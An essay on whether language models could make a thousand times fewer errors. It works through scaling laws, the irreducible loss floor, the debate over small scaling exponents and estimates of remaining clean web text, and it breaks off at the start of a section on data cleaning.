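# Whether language models can make a thousand times fewer errors, given limits on clean training text and compute

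## What a thousandfold improvement would mean

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text. People use them to answer questions, summarise documents, write software and, increasingly, carry out long pieces of work on a computer with little supervision. They also make mistakes, such as stating falsehoods, miscounting, skipping instructions and writing code that fails. One hopeful claim is that future models could make a thousand times fewer of these mistakes, or fewer still. A thousandfold reduction is three orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. The usual objection is that good training text is running out, extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains, and models end up memorising the text they already have.

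Whether a thousandfold improvement is possible depends on which quantity has to shrink by that factor. There are several candidates, and one of them cannot shrink that much.

### Training, loss and compute

Developers build a language model by training it to predict text. They split a very large collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give the model a sequence of them. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers call this stage pre-training. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

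The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, on average, in text it has not seen. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, in units called nats. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of one half, 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred, and zero if the probability was 1.

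Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It depends almost entirely on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, and a standard approximation is 6ND. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) checked this approximation against a fuller count. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Chinchilla, the model introduced in that paper, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

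A model's "performance" may mean its loss, its error rate (the share of answers, tasks or single steps it gets wrong), or the length of task it can finish. Researchers now express that length as a time horizon, in hours of skilled human work. The three measures tend to improve together, but not in proportion, and much confusion comes from treating a claim about one as a claim about another.

### The Chinchilla formula

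Hoffmann and his co-authors wanted to know how to divide a fixed budget of compute between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. Formulas of this kind go by the name of scaling laws.

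E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable because a writer could always have gone on differently, so even a perfect predictor could not always guess the next word. Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text, the technical name for this unpredictability. The term with N is the added loss from having a finite model, and the term with D is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the only part that a better model can remove.

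For Chinchilla, the model-size term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.94, of which about 0.25 is reducible, so a perfect predictor's loss would be only 13% lower. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to giving the true token a typical probability of about one in seven, and for a perfect predictor this would rise to a little better than one in six.

So a thousandfold cut in total loss is impossible by definition. It would mean a loss of 0.002, with the model giving the true next token a typical probability of 99.8%, and human writing is not that predictable. The formula allows a thousandfold cut in the reducible part alone, but the small exponents mean this would take vastly more compute and training text. How much more is in dispute.

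In 2020, before anyone had estimated this floor, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the progress up to GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, was not even halfway in terms of loss, and wondered what new abilities would emerge if the loss halved again. For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.00, of which only 0.31 is reducible. Losses on different collections of text are not strictly comparable, but on these numbers the loss could not have halved again. Gwern also argued that small falls in loss can bring large changes in what a model can do, and this limit does not undermine that point.

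The constants are less reliable than their apparent precision suggests. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. They traced the misfit to rounding and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early, and one of the original team's lead authors confirmed the early stopping. The new fit has E at 1.82 and steeper exponents, 0.35 and 0.37. It gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, of which 0.16, or 8%, is reducible. The correction raises the floor and leaves less room for improvement, which strengthens the conclusion about total loss.

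The formula is weaker at extrapolation. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that it matched the original data well when fitted to all of it. They then fitted it only to the training runs that used less compute and used it to predict the larger runs, the largest of which used 50 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The predictions were less accurate, and they got worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula is best read as a 2022 description of one family of models trained on one mixture of text. Textbook treatments such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still give its constants, along with the same work's rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The formula is useful here because it separates the part of the loss that training can remove from the part it cannot.

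The irreducible loss also depends on the mixture of text, so there is no single value for language. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on code from GitHub and 0.86 on posts from the forum Hacker News. Code is more regular than conversation, so a model can predict more of it.

### Three more nines

Error rates have no such floor. If a question has a right answer, a model can in principle get it right every time, however unpredictable the wording of ordinary prose may be. For example, "the capital is Paris" and "Paris is the capital" are different sequences of tokens but equally correct answers.

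Engineers count reliability in nines. A system that is right 90% of the time has one nine, one that is right 99% of the time has two, and each further nine cuts the error rate tenfold. A thousandfold improvement adds three nines. A model that gets 10% of its answers wrong would have to reduce that to 0.01%, or from 1,000 wrong answers in 10,000 to one. A model that starts at 1% wrong would have to reach 0.001%.

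The publisher O'Reilly credits the phrase "March of Nines" to Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla. He observed that each nine takes about as much engineering effort as the last, and that years of work at Tesla had added two or three. One engineer's experience with cars doesn't establish a rule for language models, but it suggests why people can differ over whether "a thousand times better" means a single leap or three long projects, one for each nine.

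In the Chinchilla work, a small fall in loss came with a much larger fall in error rate. Gopher, an earlier model, used about the same compute as Chinchilla but had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss was 1.94, 3% lower than Gopher's 1.99. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, over 7 points more than Gopher, so the error rate fell by nearly a fifth, from roughly 40% to 32.5%. One pair of models proves little about the general relation. In *First principles on AI scaling*, written before GPT-4 came out, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight tried to plot loss against scores on a large set of language tasks, but found only three comparable models and told readers not to trust the resulting line. Dynomight thought further falls in loss might bring near-perfect scores or might do very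 little.

How long a task a model can finish depends on its error rate per step. If each step goes wrong with probability p, the errors are independent, and the model never repairs one, the chance of finishing n steps is (1 − p)^n. At a 10% error rate, the model has an even chance of getting through about 7 steps. At 0.01%, it has the same chance of getting through about 6,900. Under these assumptions, a thousandfold cut in step errors lets the model finish tasks about a thousand times longer. In real tasks, one error can cause others. In the card-game simulation that O'Reilly describes, a model that miscounted a hand on the third card based every later decision on the wrong total, and early versions passed only 37% of the time. A model that notices the miscount and corrects it can finish despite many more errors than the calculation allows.

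An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Some questions have no answer that anyone could find, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever the model's size or reasoning ability. But a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. If only wrong answers count as errors, the error rate can fall by a factor of a thousand while accuracy stays below 100%. If refusals count too, the error rate cannot fall below the share of questions that are unanswerable.

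### Public claims of thousandfold gains

Executives do speak of gains of a thousand times or more, and it is worth checking what their figures measure.

On 11 March 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke at BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered for Fortune in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*. According to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman compared o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-5.4, its latest at the time. He said that getting the same answer to a hard problem had become about 1,000 times cheaper in roughly 16 months, though he was unsure of the dates. He named no particular problem and gave no measurements. His claim concerns the cost of getting a given answer and does not address the number of errors. A thousandfold fall in cost could help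 with errors indirectly, since a user could afford many more attempts at the same problem, but showing this would require a further argument about how to pick out the right attempt.

Altman had already estimated in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, which would be a thousandfold in three years. His example was the price per token, which by his figures fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. This claim, too, is about the price of a fixed level of ability.

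Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, writes in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026) that the training data going into the leading models has grown a trillionfold since 2010, from about 10^14 to over 10^26 FLOP. That equals four successive thousandfold gains. But FLOP measure compute, which the formula treats separately from data, since a developer can use more compute on the same text by making the model bigger. As a measure of compute, the figure bears out Gwern's 2020 forecast that developers would go on to train with 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's resources, since GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and 10^26 is about 300 times that. The figure does not measure the fall in errors, which nobody thinks has been trillionfold since 2010.

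Two of these claims are about price and one is about compute, so a thousandfold fall in errors would need its own evidence.

### The objection from text, compute and overfitting

The objection is easiest to see if one takes the Chinchilla formula at face value and asks what happens when developers can buy more computers but cannot find more text. The last term then stops shrinking. Extra compute can still pay for a bigger model, which works on the middle term, until that term is close to zero and there is nothing left for it to buy. These are the losses that the original constants imply:

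| Parameters | Training tokens | Model-size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Unlimited | 300 billion | 0 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.16 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.69 |

A model of unlimited size trained on Gopher's text would do no better than Chinchilla, a real model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. With Chinchilla's text, unlimited compute would remove only about a third of the reducible loss. It would remove about half with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues prefer, so the shortage of text would limit improvement less, but still limit it.

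Developers want clean text, meaning human-written text with duplicates, spam, machine-written filler and test questions filtered out. In 2024 the newsletter AI Snake Oil argued that companies were already using all the readily available sources, and that although there is always more text somewhere, each further batch costs more to get. The newsletter also objected to any use of scaling laws as forecasts, because they predict how well a model guesses the next word, whereas users care about what it can do.

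The obvious remedy is to train on the same text again. A full pass over the training text is called an epoch. Training for many epochs can cause overfitting, in which the model improves on the training text but stops improving, or even gets worse, on text it has not seen. In the extreme case, it memorizes the documents. The Chinchilla formula can't be used to estimate how serious overfitting would be, because its D counts repeated tokens as if they were new. Hoffmann and colleagues limit their conclusions to training for no more than one epoch, although Chinchilla itself was trained on its small Wikipedia portion for 3.4 epochs.

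The objection is that new text is scarce, text becomes less useful as models train on it repeatedly, and more compute cannot make up for either problem. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this objection some authority when he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The think tank CFG replied in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* that pre-training is only one part of how developers make a model.

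Those who doubt that errors can fall a thousandfold argue that the exponents in the scaling laws are small, that clean text is limited, or that no training could remove some errors. More hopeful researchers answer that developers can get much more out of existing text by filtering, repeating and rewriting it. Some of them add that errors on tasks fall faster than the loss does, and others add that a separate check can catch mistakes after the model makes them. Whether a thousandfold reduction is possible then depends largely on how much more compute the world can supply and how far error rates have already fallen.

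## The view that scaling exponents are too small

The exponent in a scaling law determines how fast the loss falls as a developer adds parameters, text or compute. If the loss falls as 1/x^α, where x is the amount of some resource, cutting the loss by a factor of k takes k^(1/α) times as much of that resource. Cutting the loss tenfold therefore takes ten times as much of the resource if the exponent is 1, a hundred times as much if it is 1/2, and ten billion times as much if it is 0.1. Some physicists and computational scientists think this arithmetic rules out large improvements in language models.

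In *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), Peter Coveney of University College London and Sauro Succi of the Italian Institute of Technology argue in detail that scaling exponents are too small. They approach the question from computer simulation, where researchers expect to know how an error shrinks as they use more computing time, and they apply the same standard to language models.

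### The comparison with simulation

Scientists who simulate airflow, for example, often divide space into a grid of points and solve the equations at each one. In one dimension, the error of a typical "second-order" method falls with the square of the number of points, so doubling the number of points cuts the error to a quarter. In higher dimensions the error falls much more slowly as points are added, because doubling the resolution in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many points. With G points in total, the error of a method of order p falls as 1/G^(p/d). For a second-order method, the exponent is 2/3 in three dimensions and 0.02 in a hundred.

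Monte Carlo methods avoid this by sampling at random. The error of an average over G independent samples shrinks as 1/G^(1/2), however many dimensions the problem has. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many samples. Scientists regard that as a steep requirement, but they accept it because beyond four dimensions the error shrinks faster than it would with a second-order grid.

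Coveney and Succi take their exponents for language models from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who fitted the loss as a power of each resource separately. The exponents are 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for training data and 0.05 for compute. Coveney and Succi treat the loss like a simulation's error and round the exponent up to 0.1, which they call generous. Cutting the loss tenfold then takes 10^(1/0.1) = 10^10 times the resources. With the compute exponent of 0.05, it takes 10^20 times the compute.

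These estimates, 10^10 and 10^20 times more compute, are for only a tenfold reduction in errors. By the same arithmetic, a thousandfold reduction would take the cube of each, or 10^30 and 10^60 times more. The largest training runs now use over 10^26 FLOP, so the higher figure would mean about 10^86 operations, roughly a million for each of the 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe.

The argument holds even if models keep improving. Coveney and Succi grant that the power laws have held over nearly six orders of magnitude and that an exponent near 0.1 is impressive for so hard a problem. A passage of 100 ten-letter words is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where a grid method would need an order of accuracy of about 100 to do as well, which is unimaginable in practice. They use "wall" to mean a point past which more resources make a model worse, and they consider the debate about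 whether one is coming fairly marginal. A model can improve indefinitely but too slowly to be worth the electricity. With an exponent of 0.1, a developer who doubled the resource every year would take ten years to halve the loss.

The reciprocals of the exponents show how steeply the required resources grow with accuracy, defined as one divided by the loss. Compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy, parameters as roughly the 13th and text as roughly the 11th. Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if the computation it requires grows as some fixed power of its size, but they rarely have powers above three in mind.

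Yet developers took these same curves as a reason to spend more. By Kaplan's figures, halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The models of 2020 were small enough that a large company could afford much of that increase, and even a modest fall in loss can be worth a great deal of money if the resulting model can do work that people pay for. The exponent therefore determines how much an improvement costs, but not whether it is worth buying. Nobody could afford a thousandfold cut, whatever it was worth, because it would cost 10^30 times the present price.

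### Two proposed causes

Coveney and Succi also suggest that extreme values are one reason the exponents are so low. In a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, values far from the average are very rare. A layer of a neural network responds nonlinearly to its input, so it can turn Gaussian inputs into non-Gaussian outputs, and Coveney and Succi argue that a network that could not do this would learn very little. In complex systems, non-Gaussian distributions often have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are common enough to matter, so accurate estimates take many more samples. In their worked example, a fat-tailed distribution whose extremes reach 100 units has a spread about 100 times the ordinary one, on a measure that gives weight to outliers. The same accuracy then takes 100^2, or 10,000, times as many samples.

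That example doesn't produce a small exponent, though, because its error still falls as one over the square root of the number of samples. The fat tail multiplies the number of samples needed for a given error by a fixed 10,000 and leaves the exponent at 1/2. A distribution with infinite variance could lower the exponent, but the paper sets that case aside because real data cannot take infinite values. It also acknowledges that a non-Gaussian distribution need not have fat tails, and that the nonlinear functions in practical models seem to guard against them. The proposed mechanism remains a conjecture, because the paper does not measure the fluctuations in a working language model or derive 0.05 or 0.1 from the theory.

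Coveney and Succi's other explanation for the small exponents is spurious correlation. They rely on a result by Calude and Longo, who showed that any large enough data set contains meaningless regularities that arise from its size alone. Coveney and Succi think these overwhelm the true regularities as the training text grows, which keeps the exponents small. But Calude and Longo's result is about which patterns exist in a data set. Showing how much those patterns affect what a model learns would take a further argument. A model that had mostly learned accidental patterns in its training text would do badly on text it had not seen, but researchers measure the loss on unseen text, and it keeps falling.

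Weak explanations do not undermine the arithmetic, which needs only the exponents. The more serious trouble is with the exponents themselves.

### The missing floor

Kaplan's formulas are pure power laws, so they allow the loss to fall to zero. The loss cannot fall below the irreducible loss, which is 1.69 nats in the Chinchilla formula. Fitting a pure power law to a curve that levels off gives an exponent that is too small, because a pure power law can represent the levelling only as slow learning.

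Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, measured this effect. They took the losses of six models from Pythia, a public family of language models, and fitted them against model size with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. They expect the same of another exponent from 2020, 0.07, which was also fitted without a floor.

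A short calculation shows where the missing part of the exponent goes. Suppose the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −γ. One per cent more compute then lowers the reducible loss by γ per cent, but it lowers the total loss by less, since the floor does not move. The apparent exponent for total loss is γ times the share of the loss that is reducible. Take γ = 1/6, a value that several recent fits support, and a floor of 1.69:

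- At a loss of 3.0, 44% is reducible and the apparent exponent is 0.073.
- At a loss of 2.5, 32% is reducible and the apparent exponent is 0.054.
- At Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, 13% is reducible and the apparent exponent is 0.021.

An exponent of 1/6 can therefore look like Kaplan's 0.05. Kaplan's 2020 fit used a different collection of text, so this example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't reproduce that fit.

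A formula with no floor also eventually predicts an impossibly low loss, and Kaplan's does so early. For Chinchilla's training compute, about 6,800 petaflop-days, it gives a loss of 1.68. That is slightly below the Chinchilla formula's value for a perfect predictor, and well below the 1.94 that formula gives for Chinchilla itself. The same caution about different collections of text applies, but the pure power law clearly cannot continue for 20 more orders of magnitude, let alone 60. The figures of 10^30 and 10^60 are for a thousandfold cut in total loss, which no model could achieve.

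Coveney and Succi anticipate part of this. They call the loss a "pseudo-metric" because zero loss may not be the right target, and they note that a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. They believe the difference between loss and error would vanish if models had to do quantitative science, but they report no experiment to support this. They also limit the paper to plain language models, excluding reasoning models, for which they consider the loss an even poorer guide. They then go back to treating the loss as an error that should reach zero.

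### The price with the floor included

The quantity that can fall a thousandfold is the reducible loss. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that its exponents are close to one-third for both model size and training text:

L = E + a/N^(1/3) + b/D^(1/3)

This has the same form as the Chinchilla formula, with a and b as constants. Its exponents are close to Chinchilla's original values (0.34 and 0.28) and to the corrected values from Besiroglu and colleagues (0.35 and 0.37).

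Training takes about 6ND operations, so a fixed amount of compute fixes the product of N and D. It also fixes the product of the two reducible terms, which is ab/(ND)^(1/3). Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best use of compute keeps the two terms equal. N and D then both grow as the square root of compute, C. Each term is inversely proportional to the cube root of N or D, so both terms and their sum fall as C^(−1/6).

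Cutting the reducible loss tenfold therefore takes 10^6 times the compute, with a model 1,000 times larger trained on 1,000 times as much text. Cutting it a thousandfold takes 10^18 times the compute, with a billion times as many parameters and a billion times as much text. When the two exponents α and β differ, the same reasoning gives a compute exponent of αβ/(α + β). The table applies this formula to the fits above and adds a fit from Barkeshli and colleagues, who refitted the Chinchilla data and got 0.178.

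| Fit | What falls | Compute exponent | Compute for a tenfold cut | Compute for a thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's compute fit, no floor | Total loss | 0.05 | 10^20 | 10^60 |
| Rounded exponent of 0.1, no floor | Total loss | 0.1 | 10^10 | 10^30 |
| Original Chinchilla formula | Reducible loss | 0.154 | 10^6.5 | 10^19.5 |
| One-third for both parameters and text | Reducible loss | 0.167 | 10^6 | 10^18 |
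| Refit of the Chinchilla data | Reducible loss | 0.178 | 10^5.6 | 10^16.9 |
| Monte Carlo sampling, for comparison | Sampling error | 0.5 | 10^2 | 10^6 |

Including the floor lowers the compute needed for a tenfold cut by many orders of magnitude, but the amount is still very large. At an exponent of 1/6, the trillionfold growth in training compute since 2010 that Suleyman describes would be enough for two tenfold cuts, and a third would take another factor of a million.

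A tenfold cut in Chinchilla's reducible loss would lower its total loss by only 12%, from 1.94 to about 1.71. Kaplan's formula, which has a tiny exponent and no floor, predicts that a 12% fall in total loss would take only about 12 times the compute, when the real figure is nearer a million times. Leaving out the floor makes the exponent look too small, but it also makes the formula greatly underestimate the compute needed for the next improvement when a model is close to the floor. People who quote the 2020 exponents as proof that scaling is hopeless are therefore using a formula that is too optimistic about the next step for a model like Chinchilla.

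None of these formulas is very reliable when extrapolated over 18 orders of magnitude of compute. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula fitted its own data worse than ordinary regression methods did, with nearly twice the error on held-out points. When they fitted each model size separately, the exponent for text ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. If the exponents for text and model size were both one-half, the compute exponent would be 1/4, and a thousandfold cut would take 10^12 times the compute instead of 10^18.

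### The pedestal

Succi and Coveney, now with the physicist Alex Hansen, respond to the objection about the floor in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026). They call the floor a "pedestal" and argue that including it changes nothing important.

Their reasoning starts from consistency, the principle in numerical analysis that a simulation's error should go to zero as it uses more grid points. If some error remains however fine the grid, the method is flawed, usually because it has broken a symmetry of the original equations. On this view, a loss that levels off above zero is a defect, and people who say that language models need not reach zero are excusing them from a basic scientific requirement. But the authors waive the requirement for the sake of argument and turn to how fast the loss falls.

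Succi and colleagues write the loss as a constant pedestal plus a part that falls with exponent 1/3. They then calculate a "running exponent", the local slope of the total loss, which is the same as the apparent exponent above. It is close to 1/3 at small sizes, but drops towards zero as the model or data set grows and the pedestal makes up more of the loss. If p is the pedestal's share of the loss at the starting size, the pedestal exceeds the falling part once the size has grown by a factor of more than ((1 − p)/p)^3. That factor is about a million for a pedestal of 1%, and 64 for one of 20%. Since real pedestals are well above 1%, they conclude that the exponent of 1/3 is irrelevant to large models, and that the small exponents of 0.05 to 0.1 describe how such models really scale.

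The calculation is correct, and the original Chinchilla constants support it. In that formula, the floor exceeds the data term for any training set above about 330 million tokens, which is tiny by current standards. The difficulty is how they interpret the running exponent.

The best possible forecast for the roll of a fair die gives each face a probability of one-sixth, and its loss is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79 nats. Once a model has learned these probabilities, it has nothing left to learn, so more data cannot lower its loss and the running exponent is zero. The pedestal argument wrongly implies that this is the worst possible scaling.

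The floor under the loss on text is of the same kind, and it would remain even if the method were perfect. The analogy with simulation also counts against the pedestal argument when the right quantities are compared. A simulation's error is its distance from the true solution. The corresponding error for a language model is the gap between its probabilities and the true ones, which is the reducible loss. In the fitted formulas, that gap goes to zero as N and D grow, so the models satisfy consistency if those formulas hold.

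So the pedestal does not justify the original figures of 10^10 and 10^20. Succi and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that the question is one of efficiency. With an exponent of 1/6, a tenfold cut in error still takes a million times the compute. That is a terrible rate by the standards of simulation, where the Monte Carlo factor of 100 already counts as poor, so it does not refute their description of continued scaling as a "recipe for energy burnout".

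### The dimension of the data

Succi and colleagues give a separate argument, taken from work by Sharma and Kaplan, that the exponents must be small. It treats learning as approximating a smooth function. A model represents text as points in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the points may lie close to a surface that far fewer coordinates can describe. The number of coordinates needed is the intrinsic dimension, d.

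If we divide a d-dimensional cube of side 1 into N equal small cubes, each has volume s^d = 1/N and so side s = N^(−1/d). Suppose a model with N parameters stores one constant value for each small cube. A smooth function changes across a small cube by an amount proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s^2, or N^(−2/d). If the model can instead fit a sloping plane in each cube, the error is proportional to s^2 and the squared error to s^4, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). This exponent, 4/d, is below 0.1 for any data with more than 40 intrinsic dimensions. Succi and colleagues put the number of dimensions for modern chatbots at around 100, which would make the exponent about 0.04.

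They add that many natural signals are rougher than this derivation assumes. For example, the velocity in a turbulent fluid varies so sharply that its exponent would be a third as large. They do not claim that language resembles turbulence, and they give no measurement of how rough language is.

Succi and colleagues introduce 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent but then use it as a ceiling. A lower bound of 0.04 allows any exponent of 0.04 or more, including 1/3. The measured exponent for model size, with the floor included, is about 0.34. If 4/d were the exact exponent, d would be about 12, far below 100. Either the intrinsic dimension of text is much lower than they suppose, or the formula does not describe language models closely.

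The derivation also gives an error that goes to zero as N grows, so it describes the reducible loss, without a pedestal. This makes it hard to combine with the previous section's argument that the pedestal alone brings an exponent of 1/3 down to between 0.05 and 0.1. If that argument is right, there is no small exponent left to explain by the dimension of the data.

Barkeshli and colleagues question whether the picture applies at all, because text is a sequence of discrete tokens and they see no obvious smooth surface on which it could lie. They also found scaling laws in data with no such surface. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict random walks on a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. At each step, the walker follows a randomly chosen link from its current point, and the model has to give the probabilities of where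 it goes next. The loss followed a power law, with an exponent of about 1.0 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data.

### Whether the exponents can change

The practical question is whether a better method could increase the exponent α. Making k times fewer errors takes k^(1/α) times the resources, so a small increase in α would save more than almost any constant-factor reduction in resources with α unchanged.

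The most common explanation of scaling laws attributes the exponents to the data. A few words and facts are very common in text and many are rare, with frequencies that follow a power law. If a model learns the common ones first, later training goes toward rarer and rarer ones, and the loss also falls as a power law. On this explanation, the exponent is a property of language, and a developer could change it only by changing the training text. The random-walk experiment shows that the explanation is at least incomplete. Barkeshli and colleagues built the graph so that neither its links nor the walks contained any power law, and they still found a scaling law.

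They then made the data more like language in steps, training the same kind of small network on sequences that reproduced only which word tends to follow which, then on text written by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and then on real web text. The exponent for model size was about 0.98 for the first, 0.55 for the one-layer transformer's text, and around 0.50 for both the two-layer transformer's text and real text. The exponent for data changed much less and stayed near 0.50. So more complex text makes the model-size exponent smaller. This also counts against the idea that spurious correlations set the exponents through the size of the data set alone, since the kind of text made such a difference.

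Contrary to the common view, Liu and Gore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology propose that general features of current models determine the exponents, whatever the details of the data. They call this universality, by analogy with physics, where very different materials can share the same exponents. Their argument combines three mechanisms that they and their colleagues worked out in earlier papers.

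The width of a model is the number of dimensions it uses to represent each token. A model needs to represent far more features of text than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with one another, causing an error that falls as one over the width. The depth of a model is its number of layers. Most layers seem to make similar small corrections, so adding layers works like averaging more estimates, and this part of the error falls as one over the depth. The number of parameters, N, grows as the width squared times the depth. With the best proportions, width and depth each grow as the cube root of N, so both parts of the error fall with an exponent of one-third in model size.

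The third mechanism concerns training. A model turns its internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function. As the model becomes confident about the next token, softmax weakens the signal for further correction, and Liu and Gore derive a loss that falls as one over the cube root of training time. In a single pass over the text, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the exponent for text is also one-third.

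The evidence for this is suggestive. When Liu and Gore fitted the training exponent on four Pythia models rather than fixing it in advance, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The Chinchilla data and the separate Farseer family of models also fit the one-third exponents. But the Pythia models vary too little in size to test the mechanisms for width and depth well, and Liu and Gore excluded models with too little training because, they argue, the formula applies only to large, well-trained ones. They describe universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification. Results from Barkeshli and colleagues also cast some doubt on it. On real text, they got a model-size exponent of about 0.35 with a standard network setup and about 0.5 with a different way of scaling the network's starting values and learning rates. They call that finding preliminary, and they tested only networks of two and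 four layers. If it held in large models, the exponent would depend on a choice that developers can make.

If universality is right, developers can improve only the coefficients, the constants a and b in the formula. Liu and Gore conclude that these deserve more research, since they depend on the architecture, the data and the training procedure. When the loss falls as C^(−1/6), halving the coefficient lowers the loss as much as using 2^6, or 64, times the compute. But the same relation means that even large savings in compute correspond to only small reductions in loss.

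Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) designed a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*. They trained models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters with it and with AdamW, a standard optimizer. AdamW would have needed up to 1.4 times the compute to reach the same loss. At an exponent of 1/6, using 1.4 times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 5.5%.

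Two details of these experiments bear on whether the exponent is constant. One suggests that a better optimizer could raise it, and the other that it falls as models grow. The new optimizer's advantage over AdamW grew with model size. If it kept growing as a power of compute, the exponent would improve as well as the coefficient, which universality rules out for a change of optimizer. However, Ferbach and colleagues fitted their losses with a floor and two power-law terms instead of one. In such a sum, the term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so the smaller exponent eventually determines how quickly the reducible loss falls. If large models follow the same pattern, their reducible loss will fall more slowly as they grow, and the estimates of 10^6 and 10^18 are too low. The largest of these runs used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly an eight-hundredth of Chinchilla's compute, so it is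 uncertain whether either trend holds at the much larger sizes relevant here.

If the exponent stays at 1/6 and compute does not increase, better methods would have to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10^18 to cut the reducible loss a thousandfold. That would take about 123 successive improvements, each cutting compute needs by a factor of 1.4.

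## The view that clean training text is running out

If the scaling exponents are near one-third, cutting the reducible loss a thousandfold takes a billion times as much training text. The whole web, before any filtering, holds less than a hundred times as much text as the largest well-documented training set of 2025. Some researchers and executives think developers have already used much of the good writing on the public web and will soon use up the rest, which some of them call "peak data".

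### How much text the public web holds

The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which the team, most of them at Epoch AI, rewrote in 2024 with different methods. They start from the number of pages in Google's index, which they infer from searches. If a word appears on one in a thousand pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. They did this with 100 words and got a median of 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Google's counts add to the uncertainty, because its ordinary search page shows about half as many results as the programming interface the team used.

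An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes, so 250 billion pages hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. Because every input is uncertain, the team repeated the calculation many times, drawing each input from a range. The median was 510 trillion tokens, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

For comparison, they also estimated that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most open training sets, has about 130 trillion tokens. For an upper bound, they estimated how much text internet users upload each year (180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024) and added up the years. That gives 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including the parts that search engines do not reach.

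Villalobos and his co-authors concluded from experiments with filters that developers can use only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model much worse. They also allowed for training on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated that repetition can help, at most, as much as having 3 to 15 times as much text. Villalobos and his co-authors capped this multiplier at 5 because reaching 15 would take a very large number of inefficient passes through the text.

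After adjusting for quality and repetition, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and multiplying by three for repetition gives 306 trillion. The amount of distinct clean text is therefore closer to 100 trillion tokens. Because the estimate already includes repetition, proposing to repeat text in order to exceed it partly counts the same gain twice.

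### What cleaning removes

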